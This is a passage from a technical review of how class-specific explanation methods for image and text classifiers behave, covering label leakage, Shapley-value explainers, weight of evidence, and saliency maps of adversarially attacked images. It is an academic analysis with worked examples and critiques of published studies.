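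They also tried ViT Shapley's explainer as a classifier, and its accuracy was 0.05% on ImageNette, far below the 10% expected from guessing. This result is probably weak evidence about the quality of its maps. After the correction to the sum, ViT Shapley's values for each class add up to $v_c(\text{all})-v_c(\varnothing)$, so the class with the largest sum should nearly always be the one the surrogate predicts. The near-zero accuracy suggests that the test used the uncorrected values, and training does nothing to make their sums meaningful.

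Fan, Yang and Ma (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization*, train the classifier and its explanation together from the start. Their network gives each patch one number per class, and the logit of a class is the sum of its numbers. A second pass processes a masked copy of the image, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i\in T}\phi_i^c(x_T)-\sum_{i\in T}\phi_i^c(x)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

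in addition to the usual classification loss. The first sum is the logit when only the patches in $T$ are visible, and the second adds up the numbers that the same patches had on the full photograph. If the grass's number depended on the head, hiding the head would change it and the two sums would tend to disagree. The extra loss therefore discourages the kind of hidden dependence that Salvage allows. But it can reach zero only if the patches contribute independently, so it may also push the network towards a simple vote among patches.

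This design has two advantages for unpredicted classes. The extra loss samples classes with equal probability, so it doesn't favour the predicted class. It also uses logits, so the values for cat don't change merely because the dog logit does.

On ImageNet, the transformer version classified 76.8% of images correctly, compared with 75.0% for the standard network. Its explanations scored 0.52 on SaCo, the test that removes groups of pixels one at a time, while the best method applied to the standard network scored 0.48. The two SaCo scores are for explanations of different networks, so the networks may account for part of the difference. Fan and colleagues don't give separate scores for non-target classes either.

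*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) also builds classifiers whose predictions come from their own Shapley values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the paper tested the values by keeping or removing the half of the features that each method ranked highest. Its classifiers did better than FastSHAP.

### One mask per class

In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) also trained a second network that covers every class in one pass, but theirs produces masks instead of Shapley values. Each mask gives every pixel a number between 0 (hide) and 1 (keep), so a mask can't show evidence against a class.

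During training, the method combines the masks of all the classes labelled in the photograph into one mask $m$, using the highest value at each pixel. It combines the masks of all the other classes into a second mask $n$. The loss then rewards four things:

- The classifier should give the correct labels when it receives only the part of the photograph that $m$ keeps.
- It should be as uncertain as possible when it receives only the part that $m$ hides.
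- Both masks should be small, although the mask for a labelled class must cover a minimum area.
- Both masks should be smooth.

The classifier never receives the part of the photograph that $n$ keeps, so the mask of an absent class is trained only to be small and smooth. On a photograph of a dog, the ideal mask for "cat" is empty, even if the dog's body strongly supports the cat logit. The method can help with a class that is in the photograph but that the classifier missed, and Stalder and colleagues trained on true labels partly for this reason. It isn't suitable for explaining why an absent class scored as high as it did.

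Their main test of class sensitivity has the same limitation. They took photographs containing one of five VOC classes, applied the mask for each of the five in turn, and recorded the probability of the class in the photograph. On photographs of cats, the cat probability averaged 73% without a mask, 61% with the cat mask and 6% with the dog mask. RISE's dog mask left it at 42%. A classifier with no information would give each of VOC's 20 classes 5%, so the new method's dog mask must have hidden nearly everything. This shows that the masks differ between classes, but not that the dog mask found the evidence for dog. Testing that would require recording the dog probability with the dog mask applied to a photograph of a cat.

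On photographs of people, the mask for "person" raised that class's probability from 69.4% to 71.0%. This is a small case of *label leakage*, in which an explanation makes the explained class look more likely than the full input does.

### The price of a trained explainer

Training ViT Shapley's explainer took about 19 hours for ImageNette and 60 hours for MURA on two graphics cards, not counting the time to fine-tune the surrogate. Each new classifier or collection of images needs a new explainer. KernelSHAP takes 30 minutes to 2 hours per image, so 19 hours of training saves time after about 10 to 38 photographs. Compared with RISE, training saves time only after more than 8,000 photographs. Training an explainer therefore makes sense for a hospital that wants maps for every scan, but not for a researcher with a few puzzling photographs.

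The number of classes may be a bigger obstacle. On ImageNette, a typical losing class has a probability of about 0.1 on a blank image and almost zero on the full one. With 1,000 classes, the blank-image probability is about 0.001. Leaving such a class out of the explanation would usually add only about a millionth to the squared error, while errors for the predicted class can be close to 1. ViT Shapley's training would therefore do almost nothing to improve the explainer's maps for the other 999 classes. Explaining logits or log-odds instead of probabilities should reduce this problem.

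Covert and colleagues tested at most 37 classes. On Pets, ViT Shapley's insertion score for non-target classes was only 1.6 times that of RISE, compared with four times on ImageNette. The gap may be smaller on Pets because it has more classes, but Pets also has far fewer training photographs per class.

Fan and colleagues ran ViT Shapley on ImageNet, where it had a SaCo coefficient of 0.41, compared with 0.44 for relevance propagation. In an earlier study on ImageNette, ViT Shapley beat relevance propagation on every measure. ImageNet's larger number of classes may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different tests, and Fan and colleagues tested a standard network instead of one fine-tuned on masked images.

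Because of that difference, their main objection is that FastSHAP and ViT Shapley explain the surrogate rather than the classifier people use. Suppose, for example, that a classifier recognises dogs by the head alone, half of the photographs show dogs, and every dog, but no other animal, wears a collar. When the head is hidden, the surrogate has to predict the classifier's output from what remains, and a visible collar is enough to predict it correctly. The surrogate's dog probability is 0.5 when nothing is visible, and 1 when the head, the collar or both are visible. The Shapley values for the head and the collar are then both 0.25, so the map gives half the credit to the collar, which the original classifier doesn't use.

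Real maps may contain the same error. Covert and colleagues found that ViT Shapley often highlighted background associated with the true class, such as the face of a man holding a tench (a kind of fish). They concluded that such features tended to mislead the network. But the surrogate may have learned that photographs with such faces usually contain a tench.

Anyone training their own classifier can avoid the surrogate by hiding random patches during the original training. When Covert and colleagues did this on ImageNette, ViT Shapley still got the best scores for the true class. Anyone using an existing classifier can check individual patches, since most transformers tolerate a few missing ones. In the example, hiding only the collar and rerunning the original classifier would leave the dog score unchanged and expose the mistake.

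## Can an explanation make an unlikely class look likely?

People usually look only at the highest-scoring parts of a map, and software often hides the rest. If the map is for a class the classifier did not predict, seeing only those parts can make the class look far more likely than it is.

In the three-patch photograph, the exact map for the cat logit ranks the body highest. With only the body visible, the classifier gives cat a probability of 0.488, the same as dog, but on the whole photograph it gives cat only 0.119. Although the body is the best evidence for cat, someone who saw only the body would conclude that the classifier rates cat and dog as equally likely.

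### How a choice of evidence leaks the answer

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, trace this label leakage to methods that compute a separate map for each class. Such a method gives low scores to features that count against the explained class, so people who look only at the top few features don't see them. In one of their invented examples, a patient has a 55% chance of being readmitted to hospital, based on the discharge summary. If the explanation leaves the word "denies" out of "denies chest pain", the chance appears to be 80%.

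Their proof uses an example with two features, each either 0 or 1. The first feature is 1 in 80% of inputs and the second in 50%. A class has probability 1 when the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, and probability 0.5 otherwise. The explanation shows only the first feature when that feature is 1, and only the second otherwise. When both features are 1, the true probability is 0.5, but someone who sees only the first feature has to average the probabilities for the two possible values of the second, which gives 0.75. Over all inputs, the probability inferred this way averages 0.74, although the class occurs only 70% of the time.

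The leak is worse when someone computes the explanation for the true label, which the classifier doesn't know. The choice of features then depends on that label, so it can carry information that the input doesn't contain. Across a dataset, a few selected features can even predict the labels better than the full inputs do. Jethani and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the explanation depends on the input alone, because processing an input can't add information about its label. Their proof covers maps for the predicted class, for the classifier's second choice, and for "cat" on every photograph. Such maps can still exaggerate the probability of a class on particular inputs, as the two-feature example shows.

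### Keeping all the probabilities close to the original

As an alternative, Jethani and colleagues propose *distribution-aware* methods, which look for features that keep the probabilities of all the classes close to their values on the full input. Their SHAP-KL method gives each set $T$ of visible features the value

$$v(T)=-\sum_c P_c(x)\,\log\frac{P_c(x)}{P_c(x_T)}$$

The sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero if hiding the other features leaves the probabilities unchanged and grows as they move away from the originals. SHAP-KL then computes the Shapley value of each feature from $v$. A faster version, FastSHAP-KL, trains an explainer in the same way as FastSHAP.

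The table shows what each patch of the photograph does on its own.

| Visible | Dog | Cat | Car | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Head | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Body | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.024 | 0.344 |
| Grass | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 1.169 |

A method limited to one patch would choose the head, which leaves the probability of cat at 0.117. The SHAP-KL values are 0.61 for the head, 0.27 for the body and −0.16 for the grass. SHAP-KL avoids leakage by giving a single map for all three classes, so it can't show that the body supports cat or that the grass supports car.

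### Tests on clinical data

Jethani and colleagues compared ten methods on three medical tasks. The classifiers detected a conduction fault in heart recordings (ECGs), graded diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, and predicted readmission within 30 days from discharge summaries. They tested the methods with a form of insertion that recorded the true label's log probability, using a surrogate network trained on masked inputs.

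With maps computed for the true label, many of the class-specific methods did better with some of the features than with all of them, on all three tasks. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL did so in only two cases, and only slightly. Since the theory rules out leakage for these two methods, their gains must come from errors in the surrogate. The class-specific methods gained more, so surrogate error probably doesn't explain all of their gains.

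The comparison was less clear when the researchers explained the predicted class. The table gives average scores for seven of the methods, where closer to zero is better. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of an input. REAL-X trains a network to select a small set of features that preserves the class probabilities. SHAP-S is the class-specific counterpart of SHAP-KL.

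| Method | Distribution-aware | ECG | Retina | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-KL | Yes | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | Yes | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| REAL-X | Yes | −0.068 | −1.879 | – |
| SHAP-S | No | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| FastSHAP | No | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| LIME | No | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| Grad-CAM | No | −0.069 | −1.988 | – |

The fairest comparison is between SHAP-KL and SHAP-S, which differ only in how they value a set of features. SHAP-KL was much better on CIFAR-10 (−1.008 against −1.461), clearly better on ECGs, slightly better on retinas and slightly worse on the summaries. The retinal scores are hard to interpret because five of the ten methods did worse than −1.61, the score from giving each of the five disease grades a probability of 0.2. A likely reason is that the test used equal numbers of images from each grade,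 while nearly three quarters of the original collection were normal eyes, so the surrogate greatly underestimated how common disease was in the test.

None of this tests maps for classes that were neither true nor predicted. The only unpredicted classes the researchers explained were the true labels of misclassified inputs.

### The case for explaining one class anyway

Someone can ask for a map for cat without believing that the photograph probably shows a cat. Jethani and colleagues accept this point. If a classifier predicts which molecules stop a bacterium from growing, a chemist may want to know which parts of a molecule favour that outcome, even if it is unlikely. They regard how best to evaluate such an explanation as an open question.

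This is a good defence of the maps, but it depends on readers knowing how likely the class is. Readers would know this if the probability of 0.119 were printed beside the cat map. Showing the whole signed map helps less than one might expect because the cat-logit map contains only support for cat. Jethani and colleagues advise users to look at the maps for all the other classes too, but doubt that people will do so much work.

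### A limousine from a picture of a lizard

Leaving out evidence is one way to make a class look likely. A method that searches for the best mask can also create evidence that was never in the photograph. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied this problem with masks of the form

$$e = m\odot x+(1-m)\odot r$$

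where $x$ is the photograph, $r$ is a plain grey image and $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each colour channel of each pixel. The result $e$ can therefore only be the photograph with some of its colours faded towards grey. In one version of the method, the search starts from the grey image ($m=0$) and restores whatever raises the probability of the explained class. A penalty on the size of the mask normally keeps the restored area small.

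Although the mask can only give each pixel a colour between grey and the original, the search in effect built an adversarial input from a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard. The resulting picture contained mostly faint artificial structures, but the network VGG16 classified it as a limousine with a probability of 1.

Wagner and colleagues then measured how often this happens. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs for which the network gave the correct class a probability close to 1, and searched for a mask for the class with the lowest probability, removing the penalty on mask size to make the search easier. They found a mask for every photograph on all four networks. They tested only one class per photograph, but the least likely class should be among the hardest to find a mask for, so a mask could probably be found for almost any ImageNet class.

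Their defence limits what each unit inside the network may do. If $h_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on the original photograph, then in a network with ReLU the masked picture should satisfy

$$0\le h_i(e)\le h_i(x)$$

A unit that detects wheels may therefore respond to the masked picture only where it responded in the photograph, and no more strongly. The method enforces this during the search by discarding any gradient that passes through a unit whose response is outside these limits. The network still calculates the class scores in the same way. With the defence, the search succeeded on 0.2% of the photographs for VGG16 and on none for AlexNet, ResNet50 and GoogleNet. *HyenaPixel* (2024) later used the defended masks on newer networks, including transformers, but only to make pictures for inspection.

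The rates are convincing evidence that the defence stops invented features, but it doesn't prevent leakage. The defence should allow a mask that keeps the dog's body and fades out the head, because that mask uses only features that were in the photograph. Yet the mask raises the probability of cat from 0.119 to 0.488. The test couldn't detect this because it used classes with no visible evidence in the photograph and counted an empty mask as the right answer.

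The undefended limousine mask also shows something true about the network, which classifies the altered picture as a limousine. But the mask doesn't explain the score that "limousine" received on the original photograph.

### Pros and cons in a review

A customer review often contains good reasons for both a positive and a negative verdict. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a system called CAR to find both. For each class, it selects a *rationale*, a short set of mostly consecutive words that supports the class, whether or not the class is correct.

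Training for the class "positive" involves three networks. One generator selects words from positive reviews, and a second selects words from negative reviews. A discriminator receives only the selected words and predicts whether they came from a positive or a negative review. The first generator is trained to help the discriminator predict correctly, while the second is trained to make it mistake words from a negative review for words from a positive one. Training for the class "negative" is separate but works the same way.

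Chang and colleagues analyse the game for a simplified case in which words occur independently. Suppose the first generator selects a word in a share $f$ of positive reviews, and the word occurs in a share $n$ of negative reviews. The second generator's best strategy is to select it in a share $\min(f,n)$ of negative reviews. If the first generator selects commas, the second can copy it perfectly, because negative reviews contain commas too. If the first selects "excellent" in 30% of positive reviews and only 5% of negative reviews contain the word, the second can select it in at most 5% of negative reviews. Both generators therefore end up selecting words that are typical of positive reviews. This also prevents a generator from signalling the class through punctuation, a known form of cheating.

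For example, in one positive review of a beer's appearance, the rationale for the correct label describes a frothy head "with excellent retention". The rationale for the wrong label is "really light body like water", which describes how the beer feels in the mouth rather than how it looks.

In the main human test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each review with all but the selected words blacked out, and guessed the verdict and which aspect of the beer or hotel it concerned. For rationales supporting the wrong label, Chang and colleagues counted a success only when the worker chose both the wrong verdict and the intended aspect, but they also reported results for verdict and aspect separately. They compared CAR with generators trained to raise the logits of a fixed classifier.

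| Aspect reviewed | CAR, wrong verdict chosen | CAR, wrong verdict and intended aspect | Fixed classifier, wrong verdict and intended aspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 68% | 41% | 28% |
| Beer, aroma | 59% | 13% | 24% |
| Beer, palate | 69% | 43% | 25% |
| Hotel, location | 53% | 41% | 34% |
| Hotel, service | 56% | 36% | 35% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 62% | 8% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50% for the verdict alone and about 17% for the verdict and aspect together. With about 100 reviews per aspect, the hotel results for location and service are too close to 50% to show that the words persuaded anyone. The beer results for appearance and palate do show that the words persuaded workers, even though the instructions warned them that the blacked-out words might be a trick.

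These successes are deliberate label leakage, since the words made a false label look true. This is harmless if the reader knows that the words are only one side of the argument, but it would be a serious fault if someone took them for a summary of the review.

CAR in this form can't reveal anything about a particular classifier, because it learns from the dataset's labels without using a classifier's output. Chang and colleagues suggest training it on a classifier's predictions instead. The rationales would then show which words are typical of reviews the classifier labels positive. The classifier might not use those words, as with the dog's collar in the earlier example, so someone would still have to delete them and rerun the classifier to check. The generators trained on a fixed classifier's logits are more closely tied to what it computes, but they were usually worse at persuading readers.

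### Do people believe wrong predictions?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people can judge predictions from explanations. Its 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited through Mechanical Turk, covered Grad-CAM and three kinds of network designed to be interpretable. Except in one version of the ImageNet studies, the researchers hid the class names so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about birds or objects.

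In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. For ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust even wrong predictions.

The study can't establish that the explanations caused the trust, because no group judged the predictions without them. Such a group would have had no basis for judging, since the class names were hidden. The participants may have assumed that a classifier is usually right. Better support comes from earlier experiments that Le and colleagues review, in which people were more likely to accept a recommendation, correct or not, when it came with an explanation.

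The second task is more relevant to unpredicted classes. Participants saw maps for four classes side by side and picked the correct class, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, they were right 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. The map for the correct class therefore did not stand out when the network had predicted another class. The maps were more helpful for recognising the network's mistaken prediction, which participants identified 53.6% of the time when asked to.

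Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between participants' confidence in a prediction and how well the map matched the object's outline, so a map that scores well on an automatic test such as the pointing game is not necessarily more useful to people. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales and for hiding numbers that some networks use in their decisions. Those criticisms concern networks that compare an image with stored examples, so they mostly do not apply to the Grad-CAM results.

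### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

If explaining one class encourages people to believe in it, one remedy is to show them the evidence on every serious candidate. Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* calls this *evaluative AI* and proposes that it replace recommendations. Miller contrasts it with contrastive explanation, which in his account gives reasons for the recommended option and against the others, so the user never learns the reasons for the alternatives. He expects people to fixate less on one answer if they receive no recommendation.

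The approach takes more effort from decision makers, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that they may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. Miller himself recommends it only for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider. It therefore suits making a difficult diagnosis better than screening hundreds of scans a day.

*Weight of evidence* is one way to calculate what such a system shows. Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, proposed it as a form of explanation closer to those that people give one another. For a hypothesis $h$ and a feature $x_i$, the weight is

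$$W_h(x_i)=\log\frac{P(h\mid x_i)}{1-P(h\mid x_i)}-\log\frac{P(h)}{1-P(h)}$$

A feature's weight is the change in the log-odds of the hypothesis $h$ when someone learns the feature. By Bayes' rule, it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the feature's probability if $h$ is true to its probability if $h$ is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it.

This separates the strength of the evidence from the probability of the hypothesis. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a symptom occurs in 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. The symptom's weight is $\log 8\approx 2.1$, which is strong support. But the odds rise only from 1:99 to 8:99, so the probability is still about 7%. A display that gives both the weight and the starting odds would show a doctor that the disease is unlikely despite the strong evidence for it.

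Le and colleagues add up the weights of the separate features for each hypothesis. With two hypotheses, the total is exact if the features are independent under each of them. With three or more, it generally isn't, because "not $h$" is a mixture of several classes. Suppose three classes are equally likely beforehand, and two independent features are present.

| Class | Probability of feature 1 | Probability of feature 2 | Probability of the class given both | Total weight |
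|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.09 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.09 | −1.76 |

The classifier predicts A, but the evidence appears to count against A and in favour of B. Calculating the second feature's weight given the first would fix this, but the weights would then depend on the order of the features.

### An experiment with house prices

Le and colleagues tested the approach on lay people recruited online. Participants saw six facts about a house, such as its age and location, and estimated how likely its price was to be low, medium or high. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three groups:

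- The first group saw the classifier's prediction and the weights of evidence for it.
- The second group saw the same weights, but not the prediction.
- The third group saw the weights for all three price ranges, but not the prediction.

The main measure was the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated likelihood and the outcome. The penalty is larger for confident mistakes, at 0.81 for giving a wrong answer 90% and 0.16 for giving it 40%.

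The third group made the best decisions. It went against correct predictions slightly more often than the first group but significantly less often than the second.

The most informative comparison is between the second and third groups, because neither saw a prediction and only the third saw evidence for the other classes. The first and third groups differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show whether people benefited from seeing all the evidence or from not seeing a recommendation. Participants in the third group also wrote more about the evidence, and less about their background knowledge, when they explained their choices.

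House prices are a favourable case because there were only three classes and six familiar facts, and the classifier was a simple one (naive Bayes) that directly supplies the probabilities in the formula. Photographs have no ready-made list of facts, so *Visual Evaluative AI* calculates weights for visual concepts. These weights depend on whether the concepts match what the network detects, which a user comparing two diagnoses cannot check from the display.

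## What do the maps show when an attack has changed the prediction?

An attack can change a prediction while altering the image too little for a person to notice. The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where the gap between the cat and dog logits is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If an attacker shifts every value slightly in the direction of its weight's sign, the small effects add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each has a weight of 0.001 or −0.001, shifting each in this way by 8/255 of its range moves the gap by about 4.7, more than twice dog's lead of 2 over cat in the three-patch photograph. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the gap by about 0.01.

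A deep network is approximately linear near any one image, and an attacker can recompute the approximation after every step. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) does this by repeating

$$x_{k+1}=\text{clip}_\epsilon\bigl(x_k-\eta\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x_k,t)\bigr)$$

where the loss $L$ falls as the attacker's class $t$ becomes more likely, $\eta$ is the step size, and the clipping keeps every value within $\epsilon$ of the original. The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) instead looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong class, by minimising the size of the change and a classification loss together. MI-FGSM takes steps like those of PGD but adds momentum, so each step partly follows the direction of the earlier ones.

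### What the two maps should show

After a successful attack, the natural comparison is between the map for the true class and the map for the attacker's class. The first attack in the table is the faint pattern on the grass from the earlier example, and the other two make the three-patch classifier predict cat in different ways. The maps list the exact contributions of the head, body and grass to each logit.

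| Effect of the attack | Dog map | Cat map | Cat probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3, 2, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 0.12 |
| Grass adds 3 to cat | 3, 2, 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.73 |
| Head no longer supports dog | 0, 2, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 0.72 |
| Head adds 2.6 more to cat, body 0.4 more | 3, 2, 0 | 3.6, 2.4, 0 | 0.73 |

After the first attack, a cat map that marks the grass is correct because it shows the classifier's mistake. The second attack changes only the dog map. A dog map that still marked the dog's head would look robust because the head is still in the picture, but it would be wrong.

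The third attack adds the new evidence for cat to the part of the image that shows the dog. The resulting cat map is the original dog map multiplied by 1.2, so software that rescales maps for display would draw the two identically. Someone who compared the map for the predicted class before and after the attack would see no change, although both maps are exact. Similar maps are therefore not enough to show that a method has failed.

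A researcher who has the clean image can check a map by restoring one patch of the attacked image at a time and rerunning the classifier. After the first attack, restoring the grass lowers the cat logit from 6 to 3 and leaves the dog logit at 5, so a cat map that left the grass blank would fail this check.

### Maps that hardly change

*Grad-CAM* gives an early example of maps for the true classes. The researchers altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat until VGG-16 predicted "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, but the maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the correct animals. The paper presents this as robustness to adversarial noise.

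The published probabilities show that the attack changed more than the airliner logit. A huge airliner logit could by itself make the probabilities of both animals tiny, but it wouldn't change the difference between their logits, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The boxer logit was about 1.4 above the tiger cat logit before the attack and about 8.7 below it afterwards, so the evidence for at least one of the animals had changed considerably. Grad-CAM's maps can't show this if they are rescaled, and the final ReLU removes any new evidence against the boxer. The maps locate the animals correctly, but this doesn't establish that they are faithful. The researchers computed no map for "airliner", the class whose evidence the attack had created.

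In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes*, Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues (2019) raised the opposite complaint. They showed a photograph of a red-winged blackbird whose saliency map looked much the same after an attack changed the prediction to red-faced cormorant. They took this as a sign that saliency maps often fail to show what went wrong. But this is only one picture, and two exact maps can look alike, as the third attack in the table shows.

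Other methods and attacks give different results. In *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022) compared Grad-CAM maps of clean and attacked images on five convolutional networks. They used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of the kind PGD repeats, and found that the highlighted region shifted consistently on every network. But if each map explained the predicted class, the shift could come from the change of class as well as from the change to the image. Separating the two effects would require maps for the same class before and after the attack.

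*Eigen-CAM* (2020) found that Grad-CAM's maps changed under attack while its own maps stayed almost identical and still covered the object. Eigen-CAM draws the main pattern in a layer's activations and does not use the layers that turn those activations into logits. Like attention rollout, it therefore gives the same map for every class, including the attacker's. The paper infers that adversarial noise mostly affects the classification layers. This can't be right as stated, because those layers receive only the activations, and an attack on the image does not alter their weights. The activations must have changed enough to change the prediction, with little effect on their main pattern.

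### Describing the change in words

Gulshad and colleagues proposed explaining attacked images with *attributes*, such as "red head" or "orange wing". Their model multiplies the features $\theta(x)$ from the classifier's network by a learned matrix $W$ to predict a value for each attribute, then chooses the class whose known attributes are closest. After the attack on the blackbird, the predicted value of "orange wing" fell and that of "red head" rose, as expected for a cormorant. A separate object detector drew boxes around the attributes.

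This addresses a weakness of heat maps. In *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples*, Gulshad (2020) points out that similar classes may differ in colour, texture, or something spread over much of the object, and that highlighting a location explains such differences poorly.

The attributes in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (Gulshad, Akata and colleagues, 2019) describe the decision of a second model, not the original classifier. On images of 200 bird species, a weak attack lowered the classifier's accuracy from 81% to 31%, while the attribute model's accuracy fell from about 77% to about 57%. For at least a quarter of the attacked images, the attribute model must have been right when the classifier was wrong, so its attributes could not explain the classifier's mistake.

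The study also reports that the attributes predicted for attacked images are consistent with the wrong class. When the attribute model itself misclassifies an image, this is partly true by construction, because the model chooses the class whose attributes are closest to the predicted ones.

### Attacks that stay inside one region

When an attack changes only part of an image, researchers know where the new evidence came from. In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) used such attacks to test explanations. They divided 112 of their own photographs into regions and attacked up to ten regions of each, one at a time, trying to make the network Inception v3 predict "wolf spider". In one photograph of several flowers, they changed only a single blossom. The successful attempts produced 608 attacked images.

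They then explained the prediction with gradient saliency, guided backpropagation and LIME. They scored each method by the overlap between its highest-ranked pixels and the attacked region, the same measure used to compare BiCAM's maps with object outlines. They ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 3 for each image at 20 different pixel counts. LIME averaged 1.36, guided backpropagation 2.06 and gradient saliency 2.58. All three did better than random selection.

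LIME had an advantage because it scores whole segments of the image, and the attacked regions were also connected areas. Guided backpropagation's second place is odd, since its maps barely depend on the explained class. It may have picked up the texture of the noise rather than evidence for a spider. Computing the map for "flower" on the same images would have tested this, but Göpfert and colleagues explained only the attacker's class.

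All the methods also marked pixels outside the attacked region. Göpfert and colleagues expected this, because the rest of the image still contributes to the prediction. In the first attack on the three-patch photograph, only half of the exact cat map lies on the grass. The attacked region explains the *change* in the cat logit, so a better test would subtract the clean image's cat map from the attacked image's. In the example, this gives (0, 0, 3).

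Hoedt, Praher and colleagues designed a stricter test in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (2022). They let the attack change the whole image, divided the change into segments, and added to the clean image only the three segments that an explanation ranked highest. The *label-flip rate* is the percentage of images whose predicted label changed when these segments were added. The table gives the rates for images with about 11 segments.

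| Network | LIME | Integrated gradients | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.5 | 52.2 | 57.8 | 60.2 |
| VGG16 | 55.4 | 40.9 | 40.6 | 49.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 44.7 | 27.2 | 27.1 | 36.2 |
| DenseNet161 | 37.8 | 22.4 | 22.8 | 19.4 |
| Inception v3 | 40.9 | 28.1 | 26.5 | 27.9 |

LIME again did best. On images, every method at least matched a simple baseline that chose the segments where the attack had changed the pixels most. On recordings, with a classifier that detects singing, LIME did worse than that baseline. Hoedt and colleagues conclude that explanations often miss the parts most relevant to a prediction.

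The low rates don't prove this, because for some images no choice of three segments may be enough. With 11 segments, there are only 165 such choices, so testers could try them all and compare each explanation with the best choice. The three gradient-based methods were also scored by the absolute values of their pixels, so a segment that counted strongly against the attacker's class could rank first.

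Hoedt and colleagues also tested images whose label changed when a single segment was altered. On Inception v3, the explanations usually failed to rank that segment first. An accurate explanation can also fail this test, because a small change can tip a close decision. Suppose dog leads cat by 0.1, and an attack on the grass adds 0.2 to the cat logit. The exact cat map is then (1, 2, 0.2), which correctly ranks the head and body above the grass. The cat maps from before and after the attack would still differ only at the grass.

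### Vision transformers under PGD

Hu and colleagues reported in 2024 that they made a transformer's explanations more faithful under attack by adding random noise to the image and then removing it with a diffusion model, a network trained for that task. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated the main tests on ImageNet. They used PGD with ten steps and a limit of 8/255, and measured how well each map separated the object from the background. The table gives the overlap averaged over object and background, where 1 is a perfect match.

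| Method | No attack | PGD | PGD, with denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Attention rollout | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Transformer attribution | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Transformer attribution, which combines attention with gradients and relevance scores, declined the most under attack, but attention rollout declined nearly as much. Rollout's formula doesn't include a class, so its decline can't come from explaining a different one. The attack must have changed the attention weights.

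Denoising recovered much of the loss for these two methods, which supports the original claim. But Grad-CAM did better on images that had been attacked and then denoised than on untouched ones, so denoising apparently does more than undo the attack. Denoising also increased the running time about tenfold. The replication's other figures matched the original less well. Hu and colleagues reported an overlap of 0.58 for Grad-CAM under PGD, but the replication found 0.42. The public code was out of date, and Kurek and colleagues could not obtain the newer version.

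None of these scores shows whether the maps were faithful. They don't distinguish maps for the true class from maps for the attacker's class, and a faithful map for the attacker's class may correctly highlight areas outside the object. Kurek and colleagues also ran removal tests, but these measured whether the network gave the correct label, which can't show whether a map highlighted the evidence for the wrong label.

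Kurek and colleagues also object to the original definition of faithfulness. It requires every image close enough to the original to have similar probabilities and a map that shares a minimum proportion of its highest-ranked parts with the original's map. A method that always marked the centre of the image would fully meet the condition on the maps. They would call a network that satisfies the definition robust, which is the better word. If an attack changes the prediction, a map that stays the same may be the unfaithful one.

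### Detecting an attack from its explanation

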